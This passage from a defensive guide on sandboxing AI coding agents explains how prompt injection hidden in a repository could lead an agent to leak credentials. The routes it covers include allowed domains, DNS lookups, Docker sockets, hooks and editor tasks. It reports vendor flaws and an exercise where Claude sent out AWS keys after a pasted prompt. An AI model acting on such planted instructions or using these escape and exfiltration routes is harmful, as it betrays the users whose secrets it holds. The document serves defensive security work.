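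Each request to Amazon carries a signature calculated with the secret key, so the proxy has to sign the request again with the real key as well as substituting the credential. Signing again requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt the traffic. Anthropic accepts masking rules only from settings outside the repository, because the rules authorize the proxy to send out a real credential.

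A hijacked test would then have only placeholders in its environment variables. While running, it could still make requests to Amazon as Ana through the proxy, so she should also limit what the keys permit.

### A Codex configuration that protects the home directory

For Codex, Ana can adapt OpenAI's workspace-only profile and put it in `~/.codex/config.toml`:

```toml
default_permissions = "workspace-only"

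[permissions.workspace-only]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.workspace-only.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
glob_scan_max_depth = 3

[permissions.workspace-only.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"

[permissions.workspace-only.network]
enabled = false
```

| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `default_permissions` | Selects the profile for new sessions. |
| `[permissions.workspace-only]` | Starts the profile's definition. |
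| `extends` | Keeps the workspace writable and the built-in protections for directories such as `.git`. |
| `[permissions.workspace-only.filesystem]` | Starts the rules for files. |
| `":root" = "deny"` | Blocks the whole disk, including Ana's home directory, unless a more specific rule grants access. |
| `":minimal" = "read"` | Readmits the system files that common tools need. |
| `glob_scan_max_depth` | Limits how deep Codex searches for files that match a wildcard rule. |
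| `[permissions.workspace-only.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]` | Starts the rules that apply inside the workspace. |
| `"**/*.env" = "deny"` | Blocks matching password files in the workspace. |
| `[permissions.workspace-only.network]` | Starts the network rules. |
| `enabled = false` | Keeps the network off. |

The inherited rule for the workspace is more specific than the block on the whole disk, so the agent can still read and edit the project. If Ana's tests use a version of Node installed in her home directory, they may fail until she adds a line such as `"~/.nvm" = "read"`.

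On Linux, Codex looks for files that match the `.env` rule before it starts the sandbox. With a search depth of three, it could miss a password file deeper in the project. Ana can increase the depth, which makes Codex start more slowly, or list a known file by its exact path.

The profile restricts files and network connections, so keys in environment variables have to be protected separately. It applies only to local commands run in the sandbox. Tool servers and commands that Ana approves to run outside the sandbox are subject to other controls.

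If any loaded configuration file contains `sandbox_mode`, or Ana starts Codex with the `--sandbox` option, Codex normally uses the older sandbox system instead of her profile. That system's `workspace-write` mode would make the credentials readable again, even with the new rules still in her configuration file.

Codex has a command that runs a program in the sandbox without involving the model. On Linux, Ana can test her profile with this:

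```
codex sandbox linux --permissions-profile workspace-only cat ~/.aws/credentials
```

The read should fail. Because this command names the profile explicitly, she should also start an ordinary session and ask the agent to read a harmless file outside the workspace. This can show whether an old setting has replaced the profile.

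## Data that leaves through permitted channels

Suppose Ana's sandbox blocks the agent's commands from accessing `~/.aws`. The agent still has to read her project, which may contain customer records or a forgotten password, and it usually has to reach a few servers. If the hidden comment gets the model to read a permitted file and send it to a permitted server, the attacker gets the data without bypassing the sandbox. The default read policies of Claude Code and Codex also allow commands to read the credentials file, so under those defaults Ana's keys can leave the same way.

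### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson described this problem in 1973 in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He imagines a customer who runs a stranger's program on private data. Designers already knew how to keep the program from reading data the customer hadn't granted it. The confinement problem is how to stop it from passing the granted data to the program's owner. Lampson notes that such a leak generally leaves no evidence, unlike a malfunction, which produces wrong results.

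In Ana's session, she is the customer, the agent's commands are the service, and the person who wrote the hidden comment takes the owner's place. Lampson sorts the possible leaks by the channel they use.

| Channel | Lampson's example | A counterpart in Ana's session |
|---|---|---|
| Storage that the program can write and an outsider can read | A file in the owner's directory | The agent copies a password into a test file, and Ana pushes it to a repository that the attacker can read. |
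| Legitimate output | The bill for the service | A request to an allowed server contains the password. |
| Covert effects that nobody meant for communication | The load that the program puts on the computer | The agent varies the timing of permitted requests, and an observer decodes the pattern. |

Total isolation would close all of these channels, but Lampson considers it impractical because the program couldn't make even ordinary requests to the operating system, which can leak data. For example, if the system locks files while programs use them, a program with read-only access to a file can signal to a cooperating program by opening and closing the file. Instead of total isolation, Lampson lets a confined program call another program if the customer trusts the second program or confines it too.

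For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposes "masking", in which the customer determines everything the program puts into the channel. For a legitimate channel such as the bill, the customer can calculate the amount in advance, as a company does when it sends a purchase order. To mask covert channels, the operating system may have to slow the program down or add unnecessary disk activity. Accepting some leakage and limiting its rate adds less overhead.

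According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that systems could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels was unreasonably slow. His view of legitimate channels looks too optimistic for coding agents. A customer can calculate the few fields on a bill, but nobody can work out in advance exactly what an agent should send to a code repository.

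Limiting the rate of a leak protects a large database better than an access key. An AWS secret access key has 40 characters, or about 240 bits, so a channel that carries one bit per second could transmit it in four minutes. Attackers rarely need a channel that slow, because most agents have much faster ones that someone opened on purpose.

### From one tool result to the next tool call

If `cat` prints a password, the model receives it and can copy it into its next tool call, which may run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's web-fetching tool or a local MCP server can therefore send out data that was read by a sandboxed command with no network connection.

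One approval can open a domain to both sandboxed commands and the web-fetching tool. According to Anthropic, when a sandboxed command needs a new domain and the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the answer as a permission rule for the web-fetching tool. The rule also lets sandboxed commands reach the domain in later sessions.

Lampson's rule about calls to other programs explains the weakness. Ana has to trust or confine the agent program because it receives the command's output. She may trust its developers, but the program carries out tool calls from a model that may be following an attacker's instructions. An outer sandbox would confine the agent program but would still have to leave open a connection to the model's provider.

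Anthropic also has proxies that can use a small, fast classifier to check a tool's result for planted instructions before the model receives it. This adds delay and can miss some instructions, but the company prefers it to searching the logs afterwards, because once an agent has sent the data, the log shows only a successful, authorized request.

### Instructions that came through the user

In a February 2026 Anthropic exercise, an employee received a prompt in an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague to run something. Given the prompt, Claude sent out AWS credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The exercise shows that the model's own judgment can be of little help when a request appears to come from its user.

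Anthropic says its defenses in the model depend on what the user intends. Because the user had supplied the instructions, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. The company thinks a human contractor would have followed the same script, and concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking either the read or the outgoing request.

The 25 runs all used one prompt, so the result measures how reliably that prompt worked once someone had pasted it, not how often employees fall for such emails. But an attacker needs only one employee to paste the prompt, and in these runs the model offered almost no protection after that.

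After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

If Claude Code's sandbox requests approval for the unfamiliar domain, someone who has just pasted the prompt in good faith may well grant it. With `strictAllowlist` set, Claude Code blocks the connection without requesting approval. Ana then has to add each new domain herself, and the setting doesn't limit the web-fetching tool.

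### An approved domain and an attacker's key

Outside researchers demonstrated a data theft in Claude Cowork that a strict list of allowed domains wouldn't have stopped. Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine that can access only the folders its user shares, and a proxy limits which domains those commands can reach. The list has to include `api.anthropic.com`, because Cowork can't work without Anthropic's service.

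The attack began with a file in the user's workspace that contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key (a password for programs). Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and used the attacker's key to upload them to Anthropic's file storage service. The proxy allowed the upload because the service was on its list of permitted destinations. The files ended up in the attacker's Anthropic account.

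Anthropic fixed this by adding another proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service. Each Cowork session has its own token, and the proxy passes only requests that carry it, so it rejects requests that use a key that arrived in a file. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something. The check has to happen in the virtual machine because, at the server, a request from Cowork looks like any other customer's request.

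This is close to Lampson's masking. The program still chooses most of what it sends, but the proxy determines whose account receives it. Anthropic used to think of the list as a set of safe destinations. It now describes an allowed domain as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain gives the agent every function available there. Ana could check which functions the agent would gain from each domain her project needs.

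| Allowed domain | Why Ana allows it | What else a command might do there |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider's API | To call the model | Upload files to another customer's account |
| `github.com` | To download source code | Push data to the attacker's repository |
| A package registry | To install packages | Publish a package that contains the data |
| A cloud storage service | To download test data | Upload files to the attacker's storage |

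Removing Ana's own credentials doesn't close these routes, because the attacker can include a login for any of them in the planted text. She can sometimes close a route by allowing a narrower address. For example, if a storage service gives each customer's storage its own hostname, she can allow only the one with her test data.

Wang and Zheng's Sandlock can also restrict the method and path of a web request, so it could allow downloads from a site and refuse uploads. It has to decrypt encrypted traffic to enforce such rules, and the programs in the sandbox have to trust its certificate. A rule about paths can't distinguish two accounts that use the same upload function, which is why Cowork's proxy checks the token.

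### What a hostname doesn't reveal

Many network filters check only the hostname. Most web traffic uses an encryption protocol called TLS, in which a program usually announces a hostname before encryption begins. The encrypted request then contains a second hostname in its Host header. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, the documentation for a cloud company's sandbox service, explains that for an ordinary allowed domain, the firewall reads the announced name and forwards the connection without decrypting it, so it never compares the two names.

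A program can exploit that gap through domain fronting, which means announcing an allowed hostname but requesting a different one. This works only if the same servers host both the allowed site and the attacker's, and accept the mismatch. Many providers reject it. Claude Code's built-in proxy has a similar weakness by default.

Vercel recommends allowing hostnames whose servers host nothing else. Its firewall can also decrypt traffic to a chosen domain and overwrite the Host header with the allowed name. In Claude Code, Ana would need to supply her own proxy to decrypt and inspect traffic, because the built-in proxy's experimental decryption doesn't filter content. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's domain lists and approval prompts don't apply to traffic sent to such a proxy, so hers would have to enforce her whole policy.

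#### Lookups that carry data

Connecting to a hostname requires looking up its numerical address through the domain name system (DNS). A lookup for a name under an attacker's domain can reach a name server that the attacker runs, so the name itself can carry data even if no connection follows. An Amazon key and its identifier total 60 characters, and a full domain name can have about 250, so both can fit in one lookup.

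Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs, had this gap. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-12039* describes an allowlist that covered web traffic but not DNS. If the sandbox's network had an internet connection, its DNS server forwarded every lookup without checking it against the allowlist. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) lists versions from 0.13.0 as affected until the fix in 0.33.0.

Amazon treated a similar report differently. The security company BeyondTrust found that the sandbox mode of Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs agents' code, allowed DNS lookups even when set to have no network access. According to The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026), an attacker could send data out in the lookups and commands back in the answers. The possible damage depended on what the service's own Amazon account could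 read. Amazon called the behavior intended and told customers who need complete isolation to run the service in a private network, preferably with a DNS firewall. Customers could reasonably have expected "no network access" to block DNS lookups.

Vercel's firewall applies its domain rules to DNS too, but a policy that lists only IP address ranges leaves DNS lookups unrestricted. In Claude Code on Linux, sandboxed commands cannot send DNS traffic directly, and the proxy looks up a hostname only after the name passes the allowlist. If the proxy looked up the name first, it would leak any data encoded in the name, even if it then refused the connection.

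A permitted hostname can also lead to the wrong machine, since whoever controls a domain decides which address it points to. Sandlock looks up each allowed hostname once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps using that address even if an attacker later changes it, but it can't accept wildcards such as `*.example.com`. Claude Code's proxy refuses hostnames that resolve only to local addresses, including the address where cloud machines can obtain credentials. Before version 2.1.284, it connected to whatever address an allowed hostname resolved to.

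#### The Vercel Sandbox certificate flaw

In October 2026, the security startup AIR disclosed a way to leak data from Vercel Sandbox without the sandbox contacting the attacker's server. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as a weakness in how servers handle digital certificates. Code in the sandbox could send a specially made certificate to an approved server, which could then pass the data along in a request to a machine the attacker controlled. The firewall correctly allowed the sandbox's connection because the destination was approved.

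AIR's co-founder, Niv Hoffman, called the leak very hard to patch. He said Vercel needed time and didn't yet know how to fix it. He thought the flaw had existed for a long time. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited it but couldn't rule that out.

The flaw became public about six weeks after Vercel (2026) ended a program that offered researchers up to $1 million in total for escaping its sandbox. The program also covered ways to get data past the firewall. Evidently, a flaw can persist through such a program when every connection the firewall handles looks legitimate.

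The problem probably extends beyond Vercel, because a filter that checks only the first destination can't control what the approved server does next. If the certificate is sent in the opening exchange of a connection, a firewall that ends the encrypted connection and opens its own shouldn't pass the certificate on. The firewall would have to decrypt traffic to every allowed domain.

### Proxies that add credentials outside the sandbox

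Since network filters leave so many gaps, the sandbox should ideally contain nothing worth stealing. Ana can keep `~/.aws` out of it, which causes little trouble unless her tests need AWS. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's password store and gives the virtual machine a session token that has fewer permissions and that Anthropic can revoke separately. But the agent has to read the code or documents it works on, so keeping credentials out of the sandbox doesn't protect those files.

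A proxy can supply the credentials for tests that have to log in, as it does when Claude Code masks them. Vercel's version works as follows.

1. The firewall, which runs outside the sandbox, creates a certificate authority for that sandbox alone, and the programs inside trust the certificates it issues.
2. A program in the sandbox sends a request without the real key.
3. The firewall decrypts the request and checks the rules for that domain.
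4. It adds the key, or replaces whatever key the program supplied, and sends the request to the real server over a new encrypted connection.

Anyone who copies a key from a file or environment variable can use it, possibly long after the sandbox has stopped. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, points out that if the key is kept outside the sandbox, an attacker who uploads the sandbox's entire contents still doesn't get it. Cloudflare (2026) offers a similar feature and lets customers replace the key without restarting anything inside the sandbox.

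Replacing the key can also block the kind of theft that worked against Cowork. If the service accepts a key only in the header that the firewall overwrites, a request with the attacker's key goes to Ana's account instead. But Vercel lets customers restrict a rule to certain paths or methods, and a request that doesn't match still reaches the domain with the attacker's key in it, so Ana needs a final rule that rejects all other requests.

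According to Anthropic, the program in the sandbox of Claude Code's web version logs in to a Git proxy with a limited credential. The proxy checks the operation, for example that a push goes only to the configured branch, before it attaches the real token. This is a much tighter limit than allowing `github.com`, but a developer has to write such a check for each service.

#### What the proxy costs

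The proxy decrypts traffic, so anyone who compromises it may be able to read private requests and steal keys. Programs that keep their own list of trusted certificates need extra configuration. Vercel's proxy can't add credentials to connections to PostgreSQL databases, and Claude Code's can't recompute the signatures on some Amazon requests, including streaming uploads.

Claude Code's option to mask credentials is easy to misconfigure. If Ana doesn't specify which hosts may receive the real value, the proxy supplies it to every domain on her allowlist. To mask only part of a file, she gives Claude Code a pattern that identifies the secret, but on Linux, if the pattern matches nothing, commands can by default read the real file. On a Mac, Claude Code can't mask files, so it normally blocks access to them, and any tool that needs them fails.

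A proxy also has to keep track of what the user approved. Docker Sandboxes keeps real keys outside its microVMs and supplies them through a proxy on the host. In November 2026, Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* reported that a malicious agent kit (a packaged configuration for an agent) could bypass this protection. After the developer approved the kit once, a later update could make the proxy send the real key to an attacker.

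According to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*, the flaw affected versions from 0.43.0 up to 0.55.0 and integrations with 13 services, including Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub. Endor Labs demonstrated the flaw with a test key, and the published findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. Version 0.55.0 makes the proxy enforce the destinations that the developer approved. Developers who ran a kit they don't fully trust should also replace their keys, because updating doesn't protect a key that has already been sent out.

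Even a perfect proxy lets a hijacked test use Ana's key while the session lasts. If the key can read every customer record in her Amazon account, the test can request those records. They are then private data inside the sandbox and can leave through the same channels as her project files.

### Separate stages for private data, strangers' text and the network

The theft requires an agent that can read private data, read text from strangers and send data out. Security people call this combination the "lethal trifecta". Wang and Zheng argue that one sandbox can't separate these three abilities, because a single legitimate step often needs them all. They recommend using Sandlock's separate stages, so that the stage that reads strangers' text has no network access and the stage with network access never receives that text.

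Ana could divide her job like this:

| Stage | Private data | Strangers' text | Network access for commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install packages | None | The packages and their setup scripts | The package registry |
| Fix and test the code | The project, but no keys | The README and the packages | None |
| Publish the fix | The changes Ana has reviewed | No model reads any | The project's repository |

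The hidden comment can mislead the model only in the second stage, where the commands have no keys to read and no network connection. Publishing doesn't need a model because an ordinary script can handle it. The agent could still put private text from the project into the fix, and Ana would have to notice it in her review.

Separating the commands isn't enough if one model manages every stage, because it would read the comment in the second stage and could act on it in the third. The second stage also needs a connection to the model's provider, so its agent program should have no web-fetching tool or MCP server that could send the project elsewhere.

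Wang and Zheng cite designs in which one component reads untrusted text and another holds the sensitive permissions. One example is the "dual-LLM" pattern, which uses two language models. They present Sandlock as a way for the kernel to enforce this separation. Anthropic suggests that a sub-agent could read the untrusted text and return structured facts rather than the text itself. It also warns that the main agent may trust a sub-agent's answer more than an ordinary tool result, which gives planted instructions another route to the main agent.

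The main drawback is that someone has to decide in advance what each stage needs. Sandlock enforces whatever division it is given, without checking that it is sensible. This approach suits a repeated job, such as fixing failing tests overnight, much better than an open-ended session in which Ana asks the agent to look something up online halfway through.

#### Changing the network rules during a session

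A simpler method uses one sandbox and reduces its network access over time. Tuttle suggests allowing access to the package registry during setup and removing that access before the agent's code runs. Vercel can change the network rules without restarting the sandbox, but the update can fail, so the controlling program has to confirm that it worked before starting anything untrusted.

The order of the steps also matters. An example in Vercel's documentation starts with full internet access, installs packages, downloads a dataset and then cuts off the network. If a package's setup script left a program running in the background, that program could read the dataset and send it out before the cutoff. It would be safer to remove general internet access after installing the packages and allow only the dataset's storage address during the download.

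Reopening the network at the end is riskier. Tuttle's sequence briefly permits a destination for the results, but by then a hostile program may have collected private data in the sandbox and saved it to send out. Lampson anticipated this when he required a confined program to keep no memory between calls. Ana can discard the sandbox after the tests and publish her reviewed changes from a new one, which requires another startup and a little copying.

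## Programs outside the sandbox that act for the agent

Many programs on Ana's laptop, including Docker, Git, her editor and the tool servers her agent uses, run outside the sandbox with at least as much access as she has. If a sandboxed command can get one of them to open `~/.aws/credentials`, the kernel checks that program's permissions, not the command's, and the read succeeds. The command can send the program a request directly, or it can leave a file in the workspace for the program to act on later.

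### Hardy's compiler

A program that lends its access to a caller in this way is called a confused deputy. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a short account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX, and any user could run it. Users could also name a file where the compiler should write debugging output. The company wanted statistics on which language features people used, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX, which held both the statistics file and the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

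Hardy considers the checks the compiler might have made and rejects each one. It couldn't refuse to write to other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't refuse all of SYSX either, because some users might have legitimate access to that directory. A rule protecting only the billing file would have left the other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct originally and became dangerous only when the compiler received its new permission.

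Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and couldn't specify which to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its use, an approach Miller, Yee and Shapiro later defended. The user would give the compiler such a reference for the debugging output, and a user with no right to change the billing records couldn't provide one for them.

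### The Docker socket and other local services

Docker takes paths from its callers, as Hardy's compiler did. The `docker` command sends requests through a Unix domain socket to the Docker daemon, a background service that normally runs as root on Linux. Callers routinely ask the daemon to start a container with a host directory mounted in it, and the daemon doesn't check whether the caller could have opened that directory itself.

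Suppose Ana, like many developers, belongs to the group of users who may connect to this socket, so that she can use Docker without `sudo`. If the hidden comment leads her agent to request a container that includes her home directory, a program in that container can read her keys. The daemon starts the container, so the container inherits none of the seccomp filters, Landlock rules or namespaces that limit the agent's shell. The `no_new_privs` flag doesn't help, because it stops the agent's processes from gaining privileges and the daemon already has them.

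Only the minimal bubblewrap policy blocks this request. The read-only policy leaves the socket in the file tree, and a read-only mount doesn't stop a program from connecting to a socket. A new network namespace doesn't stop it either if the socket has a path. Running the daemon without root would reduce the damage to the rest of the machine, but the daemon would then run as Ana, so it could still read the keys.

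Anthropic warns that allowing Docker's socket through Claude Code's sandbox effectively grants access to the host. The same documentation explains that on WSL2, Linux programs can start Windows programs by sending a request over a Unix socket to the Windows host. Claude Code's sandbox blocks that socket, so sandboxed commands can't do this. An SSH agent, another common service, holds a developer's private login keys and signs requests with them. Commands can't read the keys from it, but a command that can reach it may be able to log in to the developer's servers as the developer.

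#### Three answers to one report

In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security published a test of this problem on Macs, *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026). It examined Codex, Gemini CLI and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Their Seatbelt profiles deny whatever they don't explicitly allow, but with network access on, all three let the agent reach Docker Desktop. Docker Desktop runs containers in a virtual machine and can share the user's home directory with it, so a container could read and change files throughout that directory.

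All three sandboxes already let commands read files outside the workspace, so the main ability the agent gained in the test was writing there. For someone like Ana, who has blocked reads of her home directory, Docker would also let the agent read those files again.

Cursor rated the problem as high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that Codex wasn't meant to behave this way and paid for the report, but classed it as informational because the problem depended on the user's configuration. OpenAI said that in the current permissions model, Codex refuses Unix sockets unless the active profile allows them. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk.

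OpenAI can reasonably argue that this isn't an escape under the default settings. But Lisichkin ran Codex in `workspace-write` mode with the network on, and developers often turn on the network just to install packages. On a Mac, Seatbelt treats connecting to a Unix socket as a network operation, so a setting that seems to concern only the internet can also affect access to Docker.

### Tool servers on the host

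According to Anthropic, Claude Code itself also starts helper programs outside its command sandbox. These include hooks, local MCP servers, language servers that analyze code, and small commands such as the one that fills in the status line.

If Ana installs an MCP server that reads files and gives it access to her home directory, the model can request the credentials file through it. The server then reads the keys with her account's permissions, even if the command sandbox blocks `~/.aws`. This can happen even if the server has no bugs, because it receives a well-formed request from the agent program, and nothing in the request shows whether it originated in Ana's task or in the README.

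Moving these servers into the sandbox is difficult. Claude Cowork originally ran local MCP servers inside its virtual machine, but Anthropic moved them to the host. In the virtual machine, the servers were harder to audit and tended to break when its software changed, and some needed to communicate with programs on the host, such as databases. Anthropic now treats the servers like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to permit.

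Docker Sandboxes has a similar exception. Each sandbox is a virtual machine with its own Docker Engine, so the agent can build images and run containers without access to the host's daemon. This solves the socket problem well, but local MCP servers that a user registers through the product's gateway still run on the host, as Docker acknowledges. Ana should therefore check what each server can open, and give a file server only the directories it needs.

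### Files that another program trusts later

A sandboxed program can get a more privileged program to act for it, without contacting it directly, by writing a file whose instructions that program will carry out. This problem predates AI agents. Microsoft describes an earlier escape from the sandbox around Word on macOS, which worked by writing to a folder of instructions for programs that start when the user signs in. The operating system starts those programs itself, so they don't inherit Word's restrictions. Microsoft's fix stopped Word from writing to that folder and others like it.

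A coding agent makes the problem harder because it has to write in the workspace, and developers' tools take many of their instructions from files there. Suppose Ana uses the minimal bubblewrap policy, so no sandboxed command can find her keys. The hidden comment leads the agent to write a project file that makes her editor run a script. When she next opens the project, the script runs under her account without the sandbox's file or network restrictions, so it can read her keys and send them out.

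#### Pillar's findings

The Docker test was one of seven findings that Pillar published together. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) argues that a sandbox has to account for what the agent can run, which files it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox later do with them. Products often neglect the last of these. In almost every case, the agent stayed inside its sandbox and a trusted program outside it did the damage.

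The other six findings concern Cursor, Codex CLI and Google's AI code editor, Antigravity. Pillar and *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) report the fixed versions.

| Product | Condition that allowed the escape | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Its Python extension ran an interpreter stored in the project, which the agent could modify. | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Cursor | The sandbox protected Git's settings only under their usual path, but Cursor's Git extension also used settings stored elsewhere. | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
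| Cursor | It ran hooks from a project settings file that the agent could create. | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Codex CLI | It approved a Git command by name without accounting for options that change what the command does. | Fixed in 0.95.0, with a bounty for a high-severity flaw |
| Antigravity | The editor could automatically run tasks from a project file that the agent could write. | Severity lowered, no fix listed |
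| Antigravity | Its macOS profile allowed everything it didn't list, including system features that could start programs outside the sandbox. | Severity lowered, no fix listed |

Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of activity, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as widespread. Still, Cursor and OpenAI changed their software in response to its findings, which is good evidence that the flaws were real. Researchers demonstrated these methods, but the findings don't show how often attackers use them.

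The Cursor hook flaw arose because Cursor accepted hooks in Claude Code's format, from a file in the `.claude` directory. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, Cursor could run the commands in those hooks when the agent's turn ended, without asking the user for specific approval. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, recommends that the editor name both the command and its source file when it asks for approval, or better, run hooks in the same sandbox as the agent's other commands. A product that adopts another product's format has to protect files that its own developers didn't design.

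The Git flaw resembles the mistakes in agent programs' path checks. Cursor's rule covered the file `.git/config`, which can make Git run helper programs, but Git lets a repository keep its settings in a directory with another name. *Git directories do not have to be called .git* (Cohen, 2026) concludes that the sandbox should protect the settings Git uses, wherever they are stored. It also recommends that the editor turn off these helpers when it first examines a repository, and ask the user before trusting a repository that appeared during an agent's session.

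Antigravity blocked writes to several sensitive files, but its developers had missed the one that defines editor tasks. They could easily add it to the list, but Lisichkin (2026) argues in *A time bomb in .vscode* that the next file they miss would cause the same problem. Even allowing writes only to listed files wouldn't fully solve it, in his view, because the editor would still trust what the agent wrote. He wants the editor to stop running agent-written settings automatically.

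Google considered both Antigravity flaws hard to exploit because an attacker needs social engineering or a user who trusts a repository with planted instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports Pillar's reply that this is the everyday risk these products create. Pillar has the better argument, since Ana trusts her own project and reopening it in her editor is normal. Google has treated a related flaw more seriously. In April, CyberScoop reported that Google had patched another way for planted instructions to get around Antigravity's Secure Mode, which runs the agent's commands in a sandbox.

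### Project settings and the trust prompt

An attacker who can contribute to a repository can add the dangerous file directly, so they may not need the agent to write it. In Claude Code, some project settings used to take effect before the user agreed to trust the folder.

Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe three flaws that they reported to Anthropic for the security company Check Point.

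| Reported | What a project's settings could do | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Run hooks as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt, which didn't warn about them | A clearer warning, in August |
| September 2025 | Approve the project's own MCP servers, whose startup commands then ran before the user could answer | No MCP server starts before the user approves it, from September |
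| October 2025 | Redirect Claude Code's requests, with the user's Anthropic API key, to an attacker's server before the user could answer | No API requests before the user accepts, from December |

The first flaw let hooks run without the user's informed consent. The prompt mentioned running files "with your permission", so the researchers expected another prompt before a hook ran, but none appeared. The API key flaw didn't require running a command on the victim's machine. A stolen key could also expose files that the victim's teammates had stored in a shared workspace on Anthropic's service. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* lists version 2.0.65 as the fix.

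Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and listening for local connections as cautiously as they would a request from the internet.

Delaying project settings until the user answers the trust prompt works only if it covers every setting, including those that affect the prompt itself. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) reported in March that Claude Code still read one project setting before the prompt. A repository could select the mode that skips permission prompts, and Claude Code would then skip the trust prompt too, so the user entered a permissive session without agreeing to trust the folder.

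Even when the prompt works correctly, accepting it can let a repository run its own code before the user types anything to the agent, as Datadog Security Labs found. In Codex, the project's MCP configuration could start a program. In Claude Code, the project could change where the agent program looked for Git, so that the program's automatic checks ran a substitute from the repository. Codex already required users to review hooks, but neither method used a hook.

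A user's approval of a folder can also cover changes made after the user examined it. The security company Mindgard points out in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* that this happens in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, whichever contributor makes the change. Mindgard reported this in February 2026, and all three vendors closed the reports. Asking again after every change would be tiresome, and users would probably start accepting without reading. A product could instead ask only when a file that can start programs has changed. Without such a check, an approval that Ana gave months earlier could still cover the attacker's contribution.

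### Defences and their gaps

#### Making settings files read-only

Blocking writes to files that can start programs prevents the simplest delayed attacks. Claude Code protects its own settings this way. Its sandbox also supports linked worktrees, which are additional working copies that share a Git directory with the first. Commands run in a linked worktree can save changes to the shared directory, but the sandbox blocks writes to that directory's hooks and configuration.

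The protection has to cover files that don't exist yet. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes how Claude Code's Linux sandbox left the project's `settings.json` unprotected if the file was missing at startup. A sandboxed command could create the file and add a hook, which would run outside the sandbox when the user next started Claude Code. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* lists version 2.1.2 as the fix.

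A complete list of settings files still wouldn't cover the code that Ana asked the agent to write. The agent can edit the failing test so that it looks for `~/.aws/credentials` and runs normally if the file isn't there. The test passes in the sandbox, but if Ana then runs it from her ordinary terminal to confirm the fix, it finds the keys. Making test files read-only would prevent the agent from doing the work she gave it, so she has to review the changes before running the tests or run them in a separate sandbox.

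#### Blocking sockets

A seccomp filter that blocks the creation of Unix domain sockets stops a command from using one to contact Docker or an SSH agent. On recent kernels, Landlock can block these sockets selectively. Claude Code's filter is optional, so Ana should check that it is installed.

The filter doesn't cover services that accept network connections from the same machine, so the network rules have to block those connections too. It also doesn't apply to commands that the user has excluded from the sandbox, which often include `docker`. It can't stop a delayed attack, in which the agent writes a file that the editor acts on later, because writing a file doesn't require a socket.

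An agent that needs Docker is therefore safer with a separate Docker daemon inside a virtual machine. That daemon can mount anything on the virtual machine's own disk, but it can reach the keys only if Ana shares them with the virtual machine.

#### Enclosing the whole agent program

A sandbox around the entire agent program also covers the helpers that program starts, such as MCP servers and hooks. According to Anthropic, a development container goes further and encloses the full development environment.

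Either one also confines an easily overlooked deputy, the agent program itself. Claude Code usually has a process outside the sandbox that decides whether to enforce the restrictions on each command. Anthropic warns that a persuasive planted instruction or a careless approval can lead this process to run a command without them. Cowork's first design put the model's control software inside the virtual machine, so nothing outside could grant an exception. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork became unusable. Anthropic moved the control software out so that Claude could still help with the problem. It considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs.

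An outer sandbox doesn't restrict programs that Ana starts outside it. If the sandbox shares `~/code/app` with her laptop and she opens that directory in her usual editor, the editor can still act on files that the agent wrote. A development container helps more if the editor's Git and Python extensions also run inside it, because a planted hook or interpreter then runs in the container, which doesn't hold the keys.

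Cohen and colleagues suggest that products should also track which files came from the user, the repository or the agent, and require approval when an agent creates or changes something that starts programs automatically. An editor could then run the tasks that Ana wrote but hold her agent's tasks for approval. However, the record has to survive ordinary operations such as copying and committing files, and an agent can still influence a program through a file that nobody recognizes as executable.

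When Ana pushes the fix from her laptop, her company's build server may run the edited tests with its own credentials, including keys for publishing the software. The build server needs its own sandbox, and the job that runs the tests should have no access to those keys.

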